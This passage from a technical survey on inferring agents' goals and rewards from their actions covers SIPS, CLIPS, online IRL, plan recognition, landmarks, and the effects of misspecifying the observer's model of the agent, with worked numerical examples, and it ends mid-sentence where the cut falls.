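The remaining difficulty is the number of goals, G. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of Block Words in which the agent may be spelling any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the puzzle, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. With B = 100, scoring all 807 words could require examining about 80,000 states after each action.

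Their method, open-ended SIPS, lets the agent's partial results suggest the candidates. After each action, the observer does the following:

1. Look at the letters the agent has just stacked, and use statistics of English spelling to propose N words that would complete them.
2. Work out how well each new word explains all the actions so far, and divide by the probability of having proposed it, so that easily suggested words don't get too much weight.
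3. Update the weights of the older guesses using the latest action.
4. Resample down to N guesses and merge any duplicates.

If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the observer might propose "pink" as the goal. If the agent then stacks "t" on the "p" block, "pink" still looks like a natural completion of "ink", but step 3 removes most of its weight because an agent spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p".

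The table compares open-ended SIPS with scoring every possible word and with proposing words without checking them against the agent's plans. The probability of the true word is an average over each entire puzzle, including the early stages when many words are plausible.

| Method | Guesses | Seconds per action | Probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
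| Every word scored | 145–807 | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals only | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

With 20 guesses, the method was about 17 times as fast as scoring every word and slightly more accurate on average. An approximation can be more accurate than the exact posterior only because the model behind the posterior is imperfect. The proposals happened to favour the words that the puzzles used. With two guesses, a single run was very unreliable, since the standard deviation was larger than the average. A more careful search strategy raised the accuracy to 0.204 with 20 guesses, but took 2.14 seconds per action.

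A hundred people also tried the puzzles, typing whatever words came to mind. The study measured similarity as the overlap between two sets of probabilities, with 1 for a perfect match. Similarity to people's answers was 0.35 for open-ended SIPS with two guesses and 0.31 for scoring every word. The similarity between two groups of people was 0.44.

The method also shared one of people's weaknesses. In a puzzle whose answer was "chump", the early moves suggested "jump" and "hump". Most people, and the version of the method with two guesses, missed the answer until the last step, while the method that scored every word had already given it a substantial probability. An observer can easily miss a rare goal, even one that would explain the agent's behaviour well, if nothing in that behaviour brings it to mind.

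NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) reports that SIPS can now process more than 30 actions per second and runs 12 to 85 times as fast as exact Bayesian methods. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes SIPS as faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals. That is a great improvement on three, but the goal suggestions in Block Words depend on English spelling, so a kitchen or an office would need a different source of suggestions. Tan's proposal lists a version that works across domains as a future project.

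Other systems use programs and language models as that source. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a robot demonstrator's possible intentions as Python programs, which can specify subgoals, their order and continuous constraints. It tests each program by planning with it. *MindZero* (2026) trains a multimodal language model to output likely mental states and their probabilities directly, so the observer doesn't have to plan for each hypothesis.

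### Using what people say

A person who needs help can also ask for it, and a short request may narrow down the possible goals more than a dozen actions would. CLIPS, the system introduced in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), infers goals from both requests and actions. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and that an instruction mentions a few important steps of that plan. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan, uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words would be under that plan, and multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions.

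If the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys, the request doesn't specify which one, but the direction the person has been walking may fit only one of the plans. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain plausible. In one test with two red doors, the person asked for a red door to be opened, and the assistant chose the one that led to both of the likely gems.

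The assistant leaves its own actions out of the evidence. If it treated them as part of the person's joint plan, it could conclude from its own inactivity that the person wanted something that required no help.

On 30 maze puzzles with four gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human judges. With the instructions alone the probability was 0.55, and with the actions alone it was 0.31, barely better than guessing. The researchers had designed the puzzles so that the two kinds of evidence would complement each other. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model that could read images, gave the true goal 0.29. CLIPS's estimates of the goals correlated with people's at 0.93, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. In a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.25 from actions alone.

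In these tests, the assistant inferred the goal once, after the instruction, and did not update it while helping. It also scored every goal on the list. The paper acknowledges that this breaks down when there are too many goals, plans and possible commands.

### Beliefs, costs and unfamiliar rules

All these systems need a model of the environment, which researchers used to write by hand for each new problem. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to write this model from a description and a series of pictures. An extended version of SIPS then infers the agent's goals, beliefs and rewards, and how much it wants to avoid different actions.

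The system can adapt when a description changes the rules. In one maze, an agent walks towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think the agent's goal is gem B. If each key can open every door of its colour, people think gems A and B are about equally likely, and the system's estimates shift in the same way.

Across five versions of the maze, the system's judgements correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.79. The correlations for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered directly, ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 and were higher than the system's in two versions. When the same small vision-language model wrote the environment model but answered without the planning-based inference, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The planning-based inference therefore brought the small model's judgements about as close to people's as o3's were, and much closer in the version with reusable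 keys. The study did not combine this inference with o3, so it doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain. The system works only in discrete worlds, and it reads pictures one grid cell at a time.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the group's most recent study, returns to planning in advance. It models how people decide whether to watch someone else or explore for themselves. In the study's game, players search a 12-by-11 grid for the one wizard who holds the amulet they need, and they can spend turns watching characters who know which wizard it is. For each hypothesis about a character's goal and beliefs, the model simulates how soon the character's movements would reveal the right wizard. It recommends watching only if the expected cost is lower than that of searching alone.

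In four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at between 0.90 and 0.95. The model uses a particle filter derived from SIPS, but there were so few hypotheses and the grid was so small that the researchers could do all the planning before the game began, computing and storing the posteriors for every trajectory.

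## Other ways to update an estimate as actions arrive

SIPS does most of its planning as the agent's actions arrive. Other online methods do this planning before the first action, or avoid it by assuming more about the agent.

| Approach | Before the first action | With each new observation | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental IRL | Nothing | Several solves, starting from the last estimate | Early guesses about unseen behaviour stay in the average |
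| Control-theory estimators | Choose features for the cost and the value | A small least-squares problem | Needs optimal, varied behaviour |
| Recursive deep IRL | Nothing | One update of the cost and some short-range planning | No correction for unfinished planning |
| Plan recognition as planning | Nothing | Two plans per goal | Ignores all but the cheapest plans |
| Stored path costs | Shortest distances | A lookup per goal | Exact probabilities |
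| Landmarks | Unavoidable steps for each goal | Ticking off steps | Probabilities, and much of the early evidence |
| Values learned in advance | Train on many goals | A lookup per goal | Accuracy on rarely practised goals |

### Incremental IRL

Rerunning an ordinary IRL method whenever a new recording arrives would repeat all the earlier computation. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead divide the learning into sessions. Each session takes the MDP without its reward, the previous reward estimate, and the trajectories recorded since the last session, and returns a new estimate.

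Their method extends maximum-entropy IRL, which needs only the expert's average feature counts, so a new session can update the average without the old trajectories. If ten earlier trajectories average 0.30 on some feature and two new ones average 0.60, the new average is (10 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.60)/12 = 0.35. The search for reward weights then starts from the last session's weights, which shortens the search if they are a good starting point. The search still has to solve the MDP for each set of weights it tries, so the nested loop remains.

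Arora and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that watches two guards patrol a hallway and then has to reach a particular cell without being seen. The robot can see only part of the hallway, so the method uses the current reward estimate to predict what the guards do in the rest. The incremental version was slightly less accurate at first than a batch version that processes all the recordings together, but it was about as accurate later and ran up to four times as fast. With the whole hallway in view, the robot succeeded in about 65% of runs using the incremental version, while the batch version never exceeded 40%. Timeouts can't explain the whole difference, because the batch version ran out of time in only about 10% of runs when the robot could see everything, compared with more than half when it could see little.

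When part of the behaviour is hidden, the running average depends on guesses about the unseen stretches. The guesses for the first trajectories come from an early, poor estimate of the reward, and they can't be improved in later sessions because the method keeps only the average.

For fully observed behaviour, Arora and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learned weights explain the data than the true weights do. With K features and n trajectories, the loss in log-likelihood is at most ε with probability at least

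$$1 - 2K\exp\left(-\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}{2K^2}\right)$$

For the patrol problem, which has six features, the bound requires about 3.9 million trajectories for 95% confidence when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, so it guarantees little to an observer with a few dozen. It also limits only the loss in likelihood, and potential shaping can change the reward without changing the likelihood.

Other online methods also keep a planner in the learning loop. One by Jin and colleagues (2011) adjusts the reward after every action, but solves the MDP each time to find what the best action would have been. Rhinehart and Kitani (2017) forecast people's goals from body-worn camera video. As Arora and colleagues describe it, each session covers everything the wearer does between reaching one goal and the next, and the method runs soft value iteration in each session with the latest weights. The new weights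 therefore improve forecasts of later activities, not of the one that just ended.

### Reading the cost off a moving system

Control engineers avoid the planner by using equations that any optimal path must satisfy. They usually work in continuous time and with costs instead of rewards. Write x for the state, u for the agent's control input, r(x, u) for the cost per second and V(x) for the total cost still to come. Along an optimal path, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation holds at every moment:

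$$\nabla V(x)\cdot \dot x + r(x,u) = 0$$

The cost still to come, V, falls at the rate r at which the agent incurs cost, so r + dV/dt = 0. If the observer writes both V and r as weighted sums of known features, this equation is linear in the unknown weights. The agent's chosen input minimises the left-hand side, which gives a second set of linear equations.

*Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar, 2018) keeps a fixed number of observed moments and fits the weights to these equations by least squares. A new moment replaces an old one when it would make the equations easier to solve accurately. The computation per update therefore doesn't grow with the length of the recording.

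Consider an agent that controls its speed u along a line and pays qx² + u² per second, where x is its distance from home. Its value has the form V = sx². The observer sees it at x = 1, moving at speed −2:

1. The agent's speed minimises 2sxu + qx² + u², so 2sx + 2u = 0, which gives s = 2.
2. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation becomes −8 + q + 4 = 0, which gives q = 4.

A single observation determines the cost without a search over candidates, because the observer already knows the form of both functions and has fixed the weight on u² at 1. Some weight has to be fixed, since doubling the whole cost doesn't change the behaviour.

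Suppose the agent can also move in a second direction, with position y, speed v and an extra cost of py² + wv². If it starts at y = 0, it never moves in that direction, and the recording gives no information about p or w. Control engineers therefore require excitation, meaning that the path must vary enough to supply as many independent equations as there are unknown weights. This is an identifiability condition because exactly one set of weights fits only when it holds.

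Sometimes no path can meet the requirement for enough independent equations. Suppose the agent does start away from y = 0, and always moves home at speed v = −2y. The equations then give p = 4w but leave w free. Weights of 4 and 1 produce the same behaviour as weights of 12 and 3, so the observer cannot tell them apart however long it watches. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that assuming enough independent equations amounts to assuming a unique answer. Systems that split into separate parts can violate this assumption, and linearised models of aircraft split into lengthwise and sideways motions.

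For linear systems with quadratic costs, Town and colleagues give an estimator that works even when more than one cost would produce the observed behaviour. It converges to a cost that does so, or to the true cost, up to scale, if only one fits. The path must still be varied enough to provide at least n(n + 1)/2 suitably different recorded states, where n is the number of state variables. That is 3 states for two variables and 78 for twelve.

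These methods suit machines better than people in a maze. The one test by Self and colleagues used a simulated system with two state variables, an agent that made no mistakes, and features that could represent the true value exactly. The observer learned three unknown constants of the system's motion at the same time, and its estimate of the cost function converged. A missing feature or a systematic mistake by the agent would bias the fit. The equations also require the value to change smoothly, but in the maze, using a key on the wrong door can reduce it to zero in one step.

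### A neural cost function, updated at every step

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hand-chosen features with a neural network. The maximum-entropy likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum over sampled trajectories, which doesn't separate into one term per observation. Ghanem and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Apart from terms that they hold fixed during an update, the bound is the average cost of the observed behaviour minus the average cost of the sampled behaviour. For each observation, the method does the following:

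1. Draw one sample of behaviour from the current controller.
2. Change the network so that the expert's behaviour becomes cheaper and the sample dearer. A matrix that accumulates information about curvature sets the size of the step.
3. Improve the controller under the new cost, using a short-range planner like the one Xu and colleagues put in their loop.

The bound discards some information. Suppose the controller is equally likely to produce two samples, with costs of 0 and 4. The gradient of the likelihood gives the lower-cost sample 98% of the weight, because a good planner would nearly always choose it, but the bound weights the two equally. Guided cost learning uses unequal weights to correct for an unfinished planner, so this method can have the same bias as the single loop of Zeng and colleagues, whose objective has the same form. The curvature matrix also limits the size of the network,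 as the full matrix of second derivatives does for hypergradients.

In tests with 12 runs per task, Ghanem and colleagues measured the controller's average reward over all of training as a fraction of the expert's. Their method scored 0.99 on pole balancing, compared with 0.95 for the best competitor, and 0.68 on Mountain Car, compared with 0.25. On Hopper the scores were almost identical, at 0.803 and 0.799. Averaging over training favours methods that learn quickly, which suits online use. However, the main tests replayed one expert trajectory over successive episodes, while someone watching a live agent sees each action only once.

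### Plan recognition as planning

When the candidates are a list of goals, the observer can use an ordinary planner to compare them. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions. The rule has the usual weakness of assuming that the agent chooses perfectly. In an example Ramírez and Geffner published a year later, an agent takes a slightly roundabout walk across an 11 by 11 grid, and the rule eliminates all six possible goals.

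The later work, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), compares two costs for each goal G. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in order. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference:

$$\Delta(G) = c(G,O) - c(G,\text{not } O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\,\Delta(G))}$$

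Here β plays much the same role as α in the Boltzmann model. To get the two costs, the observer adds a fact to the planning problem that becomes true only once the observed actions have happened in order. The planner then finds the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal with this fact true, and another with it false. Any standard planner can do this, and the method still works if the observer missed some of the agent's actions.

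Suppose an agent is in an open room without doors, with the red gem six squares to the north and the blue gem four squares to the east. Each move costs 1, β = 1, and the gems are equally likely at first. The agent takes two steps north:

1. For red, the cheapest plan that includes these steps costs 6. Avoiding them requires a sidestep and costs 8, so Δ = −2 and the likelihood is 0.88.
2. For blue, a plan that includes the steps costs 2 to go north, 2 to come back and 4 to go east, or 8 in total. Going straight there costs 4, so Δ = 4 and the likelihood is 0.018.
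3. The posterior for red is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.018) = 0.98.

Blue remains possible, as it should after only two steps.

The formula considers only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half when it should be one quarter. Ramírez and Geffner accept this approximation, which works best when good plans are much more likely than worse ones.

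The main difficulty online is that the observer has to call the planner twice per goal and repeat those calls as new actions arrive. On Block Words puzzles with 20 possible words and half of the actions observed, an optimal planner took about 24 minutes to solve the 40 planning problems, and the true word was always among those rated most likely. A faster planner that accepts the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word was among those rated most likely only 54% of the time. In a network-intrusion problem with 15 goals, the faster planner took 4.4 seconds instead of 104 and lost no accuracy.

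### Stored path costs

When the agent is only walking somewhere, most of this planning is unnecessary. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), replace c(G, not O) with the cost of the best route, whether or not it passes through the observed positions. That cost doesn't depend on the observations, so the observer can compute it once. They prove that this doesn't change the difference unless every optimal route includes the observed positions.

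They then go further. If the observer scores the best route that includes the observations as the cost so far plus the cost from the current position, the cost so far is the same for every goal. Dropping it leaves the goals in the same order, so the observer can rank them from the starting point and the current position alone. With known entrances and destinations, a program can store the answer for every position in the building beforehand. The three formulas give these results for the two steps north:

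| Cost difference | Red | Blue | Posterior for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route with the steps − best without | 6 − 8 = −2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0.98 |
| Best route with the steps − best of any kind | 6 − 6 = 0 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0.97 |
| Best route from here − best from the start | 4 − 6 = −2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.88 |

On maps of connected rooms with about five possible goals, the original formula took between 14 and 35 seconds, and the second took between 2.4 and 6.8 seconds. The agents took suboptimal routes in these problems, and the two formulas gave identical probabilities in all of them. The position-only formula was at least as fast, but it matched the original probabilities in only 24% to 37% of cases. In the rest, the average difference was as large as 0.34 under some conditions. Differences like these matter to an assistant that weighs the risk of helping with the wrong goal, though a guard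 who only wants to know the most likely destination can ignore them.

In the maze with keys and doors, the observer would have to store a cost for every state, not just every square, and so would need the full table again.

### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If a gem is behind a single locked door, holding a key that opens the door is a landmark for reaching the gem. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) find the landmarks of each goal once, then score the goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. A variant gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share, and neither method has to call a planner.

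The table shows their results on Block Words with 20 goals and half of the actions observed. A method counts as correct if the true goal is among those it returns, so returning more goals makes it easier to be correct. The approximate version of the 2009 rule uses a quick estimate instead of a full plan.

| Method | Time | Correct | Goals returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-difference formula | 1,284 s | 84% | 7.2 |
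| 2009 rule, approximate version | 2.5 s | 98% | 2.6 |
| Landmarks, top score only | 0.18 s | 65% | 1.1 |
| Landmarks, 10% margin | 0.19 s | 86% | 3.1 |
| Landmarks, 20% margin | 0.20 s | 99% | 6.1 |

The cost-difference formula was probably hurt by the limit of 20 minutes per problem, which its average time suggests it often reached. Landmarks were by far the fastest, but the approximate 2009 rule was correct almost as often as landmarks with the widest margin, and it returned fewer than half as many goals. Landmarks did better than the 2009 rule in a problem about robots moving containers, where complete plans averaged 52 actions. Given a complete plan, landmarks identified the true goal every time in 0.6 seconds, while the 2009 rule identified it 68% of the time in 25 seconds.

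Landmarks are least informative early on, when an assistant most needs an answer. With a tenth of the actions in Block Words, about two per puzzle, the top-scoring word was correct 40% of the time. With the widest margin, the method returned nine of the 20 words, and these included the correct one 86% of the time. In the open room, no square between the start and either gem lies on every route, so two steps north would provide almost no information under this method. Pereira and colleagues likewise report accuracy similar to or worse than that of other methods in most domains when the observer sees 30% of the actions or fewer.

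Some landmarks are already true before the agent acts, which initially favors goals that have many of them. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) found in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* that leaving these landmarks out improves recognition.

### Values learned in advance

If the environment stays the same, the observer can do nearly all the computation before the agent acts. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate Q-function for each goal by trial and error, then compare the agent's actions with each one. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, do the same with neural networks, which can handle continuous states and actions. Both methods need more training for each new goal. To avoid this, Shamir and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, learn values for a few base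 goals and combine them into an approximate policy for any other goal.

A single network can also take the goal as one of its inputs. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, trained one on random goals in a continuous maze with four rooms. It performed nearly optimally for goals throughout the maze after about 2 million updates. Training a network for one particular goal took between 200,000 and 300,000 updates in one run, and had not converged after 2 million in another. Going by the faster run, training the shared network takes about as many updates as training separate networks for seven to ten goals. These figures don't show how accurately the shared network would identify an agent's goal. It would need further training for a maze with different walls.

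The network won't be equally good at every goal. Elhadad and Mirsky use a common technique that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the learner ended up, so the network gets less of this extra training on places that are hard to reach. An error that adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state cancels in the Boltzmann formula, but errors that change the differences between the actions' values don't.

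Suppose an agent is pursuing a goal that the network has rarely been trained on. If the network's values were correct, each of the agent's actions would have probability 0.7 under that goal and 0.4 under a common goal in roughly the same direction. Ten actions would then favour the true goal by 1.75¹⁰, or about 270 to 1. But a network that has learned little about the rare goal may rate four possible actions almost equally, giving each a probability of about 0.25. The same ten actions would then favour the common goal by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1, and more actions like these would make the observer still more confident in the wrong goal.

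The opposite mistake is also possible. If an agent that wants the common goal makes a detour, each step of it might have probability 0.1 under that goal but 0.25 under the rare one. Four such steps favour the rare goal by 39 to 1, only because the network predicts random actions for that goal. An observer can check for both problems beforehand by using an ordinary planner to generate trajectories for a sample of goals, including remote ones, and seeing which goals have the highest posterior probability.

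## When the observer's planner is not the agent's

A network that has learned little about a goal can lead an observer to misread an agent's actions, and so can any other inaccurate planner. Suppose an observer stops value iteration after two sweeps to save time. The resulting Q-values are wrong for an agent that plans perfectly but exactly right for one that looks only two actions ahead. By using them in the Boltzmann formula, the observer assumes, intentionally or not, that the agent is short-sighted. If the agent plans further ahead, the observer will mistake its foresight for an unusual preference.

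### Walking past a silver coin

An agent stands beside a silver coin. It can take the coin, which ends the episode, or walk on towards a gold coin, which it would take with its fifth action. The observer knows that the gold coin is worth 3 to the agent and wants to find out whether the silver coin is worth 1 or 0. The observer initially considers both values equally likely. Here γ = 0.9 and α = 2. The agent walks on.

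For an agent that plans fully, walking on has a Q-value of 3 × 0.9⁴ = 1.97. If the observer's planner looks only two actions ahead, its search stops before the gold coin, and it computes a Q-value of 0 for the same action.

| How far the observer looks | Chance of walking on if silver is worth 1 | Chance of walking on if silver is worth 0 | Posterior that silver is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five actions | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
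| Two actions | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

An observer with full planning learns almost nothing when the agent walks past the coin, because the agent would probably do so whether or not it wanted the coin. A short-sighted observer sees no reason for the agent to leave the coin on the ground, so it concludes that the agent probably doesn't want it.

More data makes this error worse. Suppose the silver coin is worth 1 and the agent plans fully. In ten visits, it might walk past the coin nine times and take it once. The observer who looks five actions ahead then raises the posterior probability that silver is worth 1 to 0.70, while the observer who looks two ahead puts the odds against that value at about 230,000 to 1.

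If the silver coin could have any value, the short-sighted observer's best estimate would be −0.97, which is the coin's true value minus the value of the route to the gold coin, which the observer left out. With this estimate, the observer's model reproduces the agent's choice frequencies exactly, so further visits would not expose the mistake. Removing the gold coin would expose it, because the agent would then take the silver coin 88% of the time, while the observer would predict 13%.

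### Too little computation or the wrong model

The agent can also be the short-sighted one. The silver coin's true value is 1, and the table gives the best estimate of that value with unlimited data.

| | Observer looks two actions ahead | Observer looks five actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks two actions ahead | 1.00 | 2.97 |
| Agent looks five actions ahead | −0.97 | 1.00 |

The −0.97 is an approximation error if the observer meant to model a full planner and ran out of time, in which case more computation removes it. The 2.97 is a misspecification error, which the additional computation causes. The agent takes the silver coin because it hasn't noticed the gold one, but the observer has noticed it and concludes that silver must be worth almost as much as gold.

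An observer can test for approximation error by adding computation until the answer stops changing. That test cannot detect misspecification, because the answer also stops changing when the model is wrong. In Sequential Inverse Plan Search, for example, sampling more plans for each goal can make up for an unlucky sample, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about the agent's search budget or heuristic.

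### Separating goals from planning flaws

The obvious remedy is to infer the agent's way of planning along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy, and let the observer know the agent's whole policy. For every possible reward, some planner turns it into that policy. If an agent always walks past the silver coin to the gold one, all of these explanations fit:

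- It wants the gold coin and plans well.
- It wants nothing and walks this way out of habit.
- It gets a reward for each action it happens to take, and never looks ahead.
- It hates gold coins and always chooses the worst plan for avoiding them.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward, and argue that it doesn't help:

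1. A program that specifies a planner and a reward also specifies the policy, since applying one to the other produces it. So it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. The habit explanation consists of the policy plus a reward of zero, which takes very little extra code. It is therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, also takes very little code. Any sensible explanation therefore has an opposite that is almost equally short.

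They also argue that the explanation people would accept is longer than the one based on habit. It has to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue this informally and present it as a conjecture. It may be wrong, since the shortest program for a person's behaviour might combine goals with planning. In that case the sensible explanation would be about as short as the habit one, but so would an explanation that reversed both the goals and the planning. Simplicity still wouldn't show whether the person loves gold or hates it.

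Some critics suggested counting running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the habit explanation runs as quickly as the policy itself. Other critics suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which would exclude the habit explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that an observer could divide the complexity in any proportion by using the habit explanation in some states and the never-looks-ahead explanation in others. The equal-complexity rule also would not exclude the sign reversal, which leaves the balance between planner and reward unchanged.

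In related work on agency, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial.

These results apply to an observer who is willing to consider any planner. An observer who assumes the agent looks either two or five actions ahead can tell which by removing the gold coin. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because an observer cannot infer them from behaviour alone. They think people share many of them, which would explain why people often agree about what others want.

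Evidence from inside the agent might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want Bob to win and be judging his hand by his confident manner. Alice would make the same call under either of these opposite rewards, but she would reach the decision by different steps. Interpreting those steps still requires knowing what each part of the process represents.

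The observer could also learn the agent's planner first and then its reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties.

Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses, so they don't need to describe the planner. In the coin example, the agent that plans fully loses 0.12 per visit on average by sometimes taking the silver coin. An observer who sets the limit at 0.2 would conclude that the coin is worth between 0.38 and 2.20. A limit of 0.1, which is less than the agent actually loses, would give a range of 1.17 to 2.08, which excludes the true value. If no demonstrator loses more than its limit, and some mixture of demonstrators with small limits behaves almost optimally, Kim and colleagues prove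 that the truly optimal policy is almost optimal under every reward the method has not ruled out. They also construct cases in which their set-based method can come as close as desired to the right answer, while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error on the same data.

### Which mismatches are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the observer's model of the agent are harmless when data are unlimited. Suppose the observer uses the Boltzmann model with ordinary Q-values. Even if the agent doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the agent might take any action and is most likely to take the best ones. The short-sighted agent doesn't meet this condition, because it usually takes the silver coin when walking on would be better.

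Ranking all policies correctly, including the bad ones, is more demanding because the agent must follow the Boltzmann formula, although the observer may have the wrong α. The same holds for the model with soft Q-values. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no mismatch.

A wrong discount factor, or wrong transition probabilities, can make even the inferred optimal policy wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If actions affect what happens next, any error in the assumed discount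 factor, however small, means the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. An error in the transition probabilities has the same effect.

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Adding Φ(s) − 0.99Φ(s′) to the reward doesn't change the behavior of an agent with γ = 0.99, so an observer who assumes that value can't tell whether the extra reward is there. For an agent with γ = 0.98, the terms no longer cancel, and each move leaves a penalty of 0.01Φ(s′). Entering a state with a potential of 1,000 therefore carries a penalty of 10.

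Rewards like this are possible, but an observer may have good reason to rule them out. If the reward is 1 for a single gem and 0 for everything else, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so assuming the wrong one doesn't change the inferred optimal policy. In the coin example, where only the silver coin's value is unknown, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 would estimate that value at 0.91, and one who assumes γ = 0.7 would estimate it at −0.25. The error grows gradually because the observer has already fixed everything else about the reward.

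Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result about small errors in the choice probabilities. If these probabilities change continuously with the reward, as they do in both Boltzmann models, then no limit on the errors, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1. Suppose that α = 1, a coin is worth 0.01, and leaving it is worth nothing. The agent takes the coin 50.25% of the time, but would take it 49.75% of the time if it were worth −0.01. A bias of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The distance does not depend on the size of the rewards, so this reversal is the worst possible error by that measure, even though an agent that cares so little would hardly notice the difference. But an agent that cares a great deal and chooses very unreliably would behave in the same way, and for that agent the error would matter.

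### When small mismatches cause small errors

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a worst-case result and a guarantee for an observer who picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most likely.

The worst case applies when actions are continuous. For any recording, there is an agent whose choice probabilities are as close as desired to the observer's model, but whose reward differs from the observer's estimate by at least half the range of possible values. This agent follows the model unless it has one particular reward, in which case it is more likely to choose actions in a tiny window around each recorded one. The windows are so narrow that the agent's overall behaviour barely changes, but all of the observer's data fall inside them. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because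 the agent's deviations from the model would have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

The guarantee requires the model's log-probabilities to be strongly concave. This means that when the observer plots the negative log-likelihood against the parameters, the curve bends upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c > 0. With unlimited data, the argument is short:

1. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choice probabilities and the model's, both at the true parameters θ*.
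2. The average negative log-likelihood at θ* is the entropy of the agent's choices plus D. No parameters can bring it below the entropy, so the observer's estimate θ̃ improves on θ* by at most D.
3. Because of the curvature, a point at distance x from the minimum lies at least cx²/2 above it. Therefore

$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2D}{c}$$

In the coin example, D is 1.50 for the observer who looks two actions ahead, and c is 0.42 between the true value and the estimate. The bound on the squared error is 7.1, and the actual squared error is 3.9. The theorem guarantees a small error when the mismatch is small, but the mismatch here is large.

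For an agent and an observer with different discount factors γ* and γ̃, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself:

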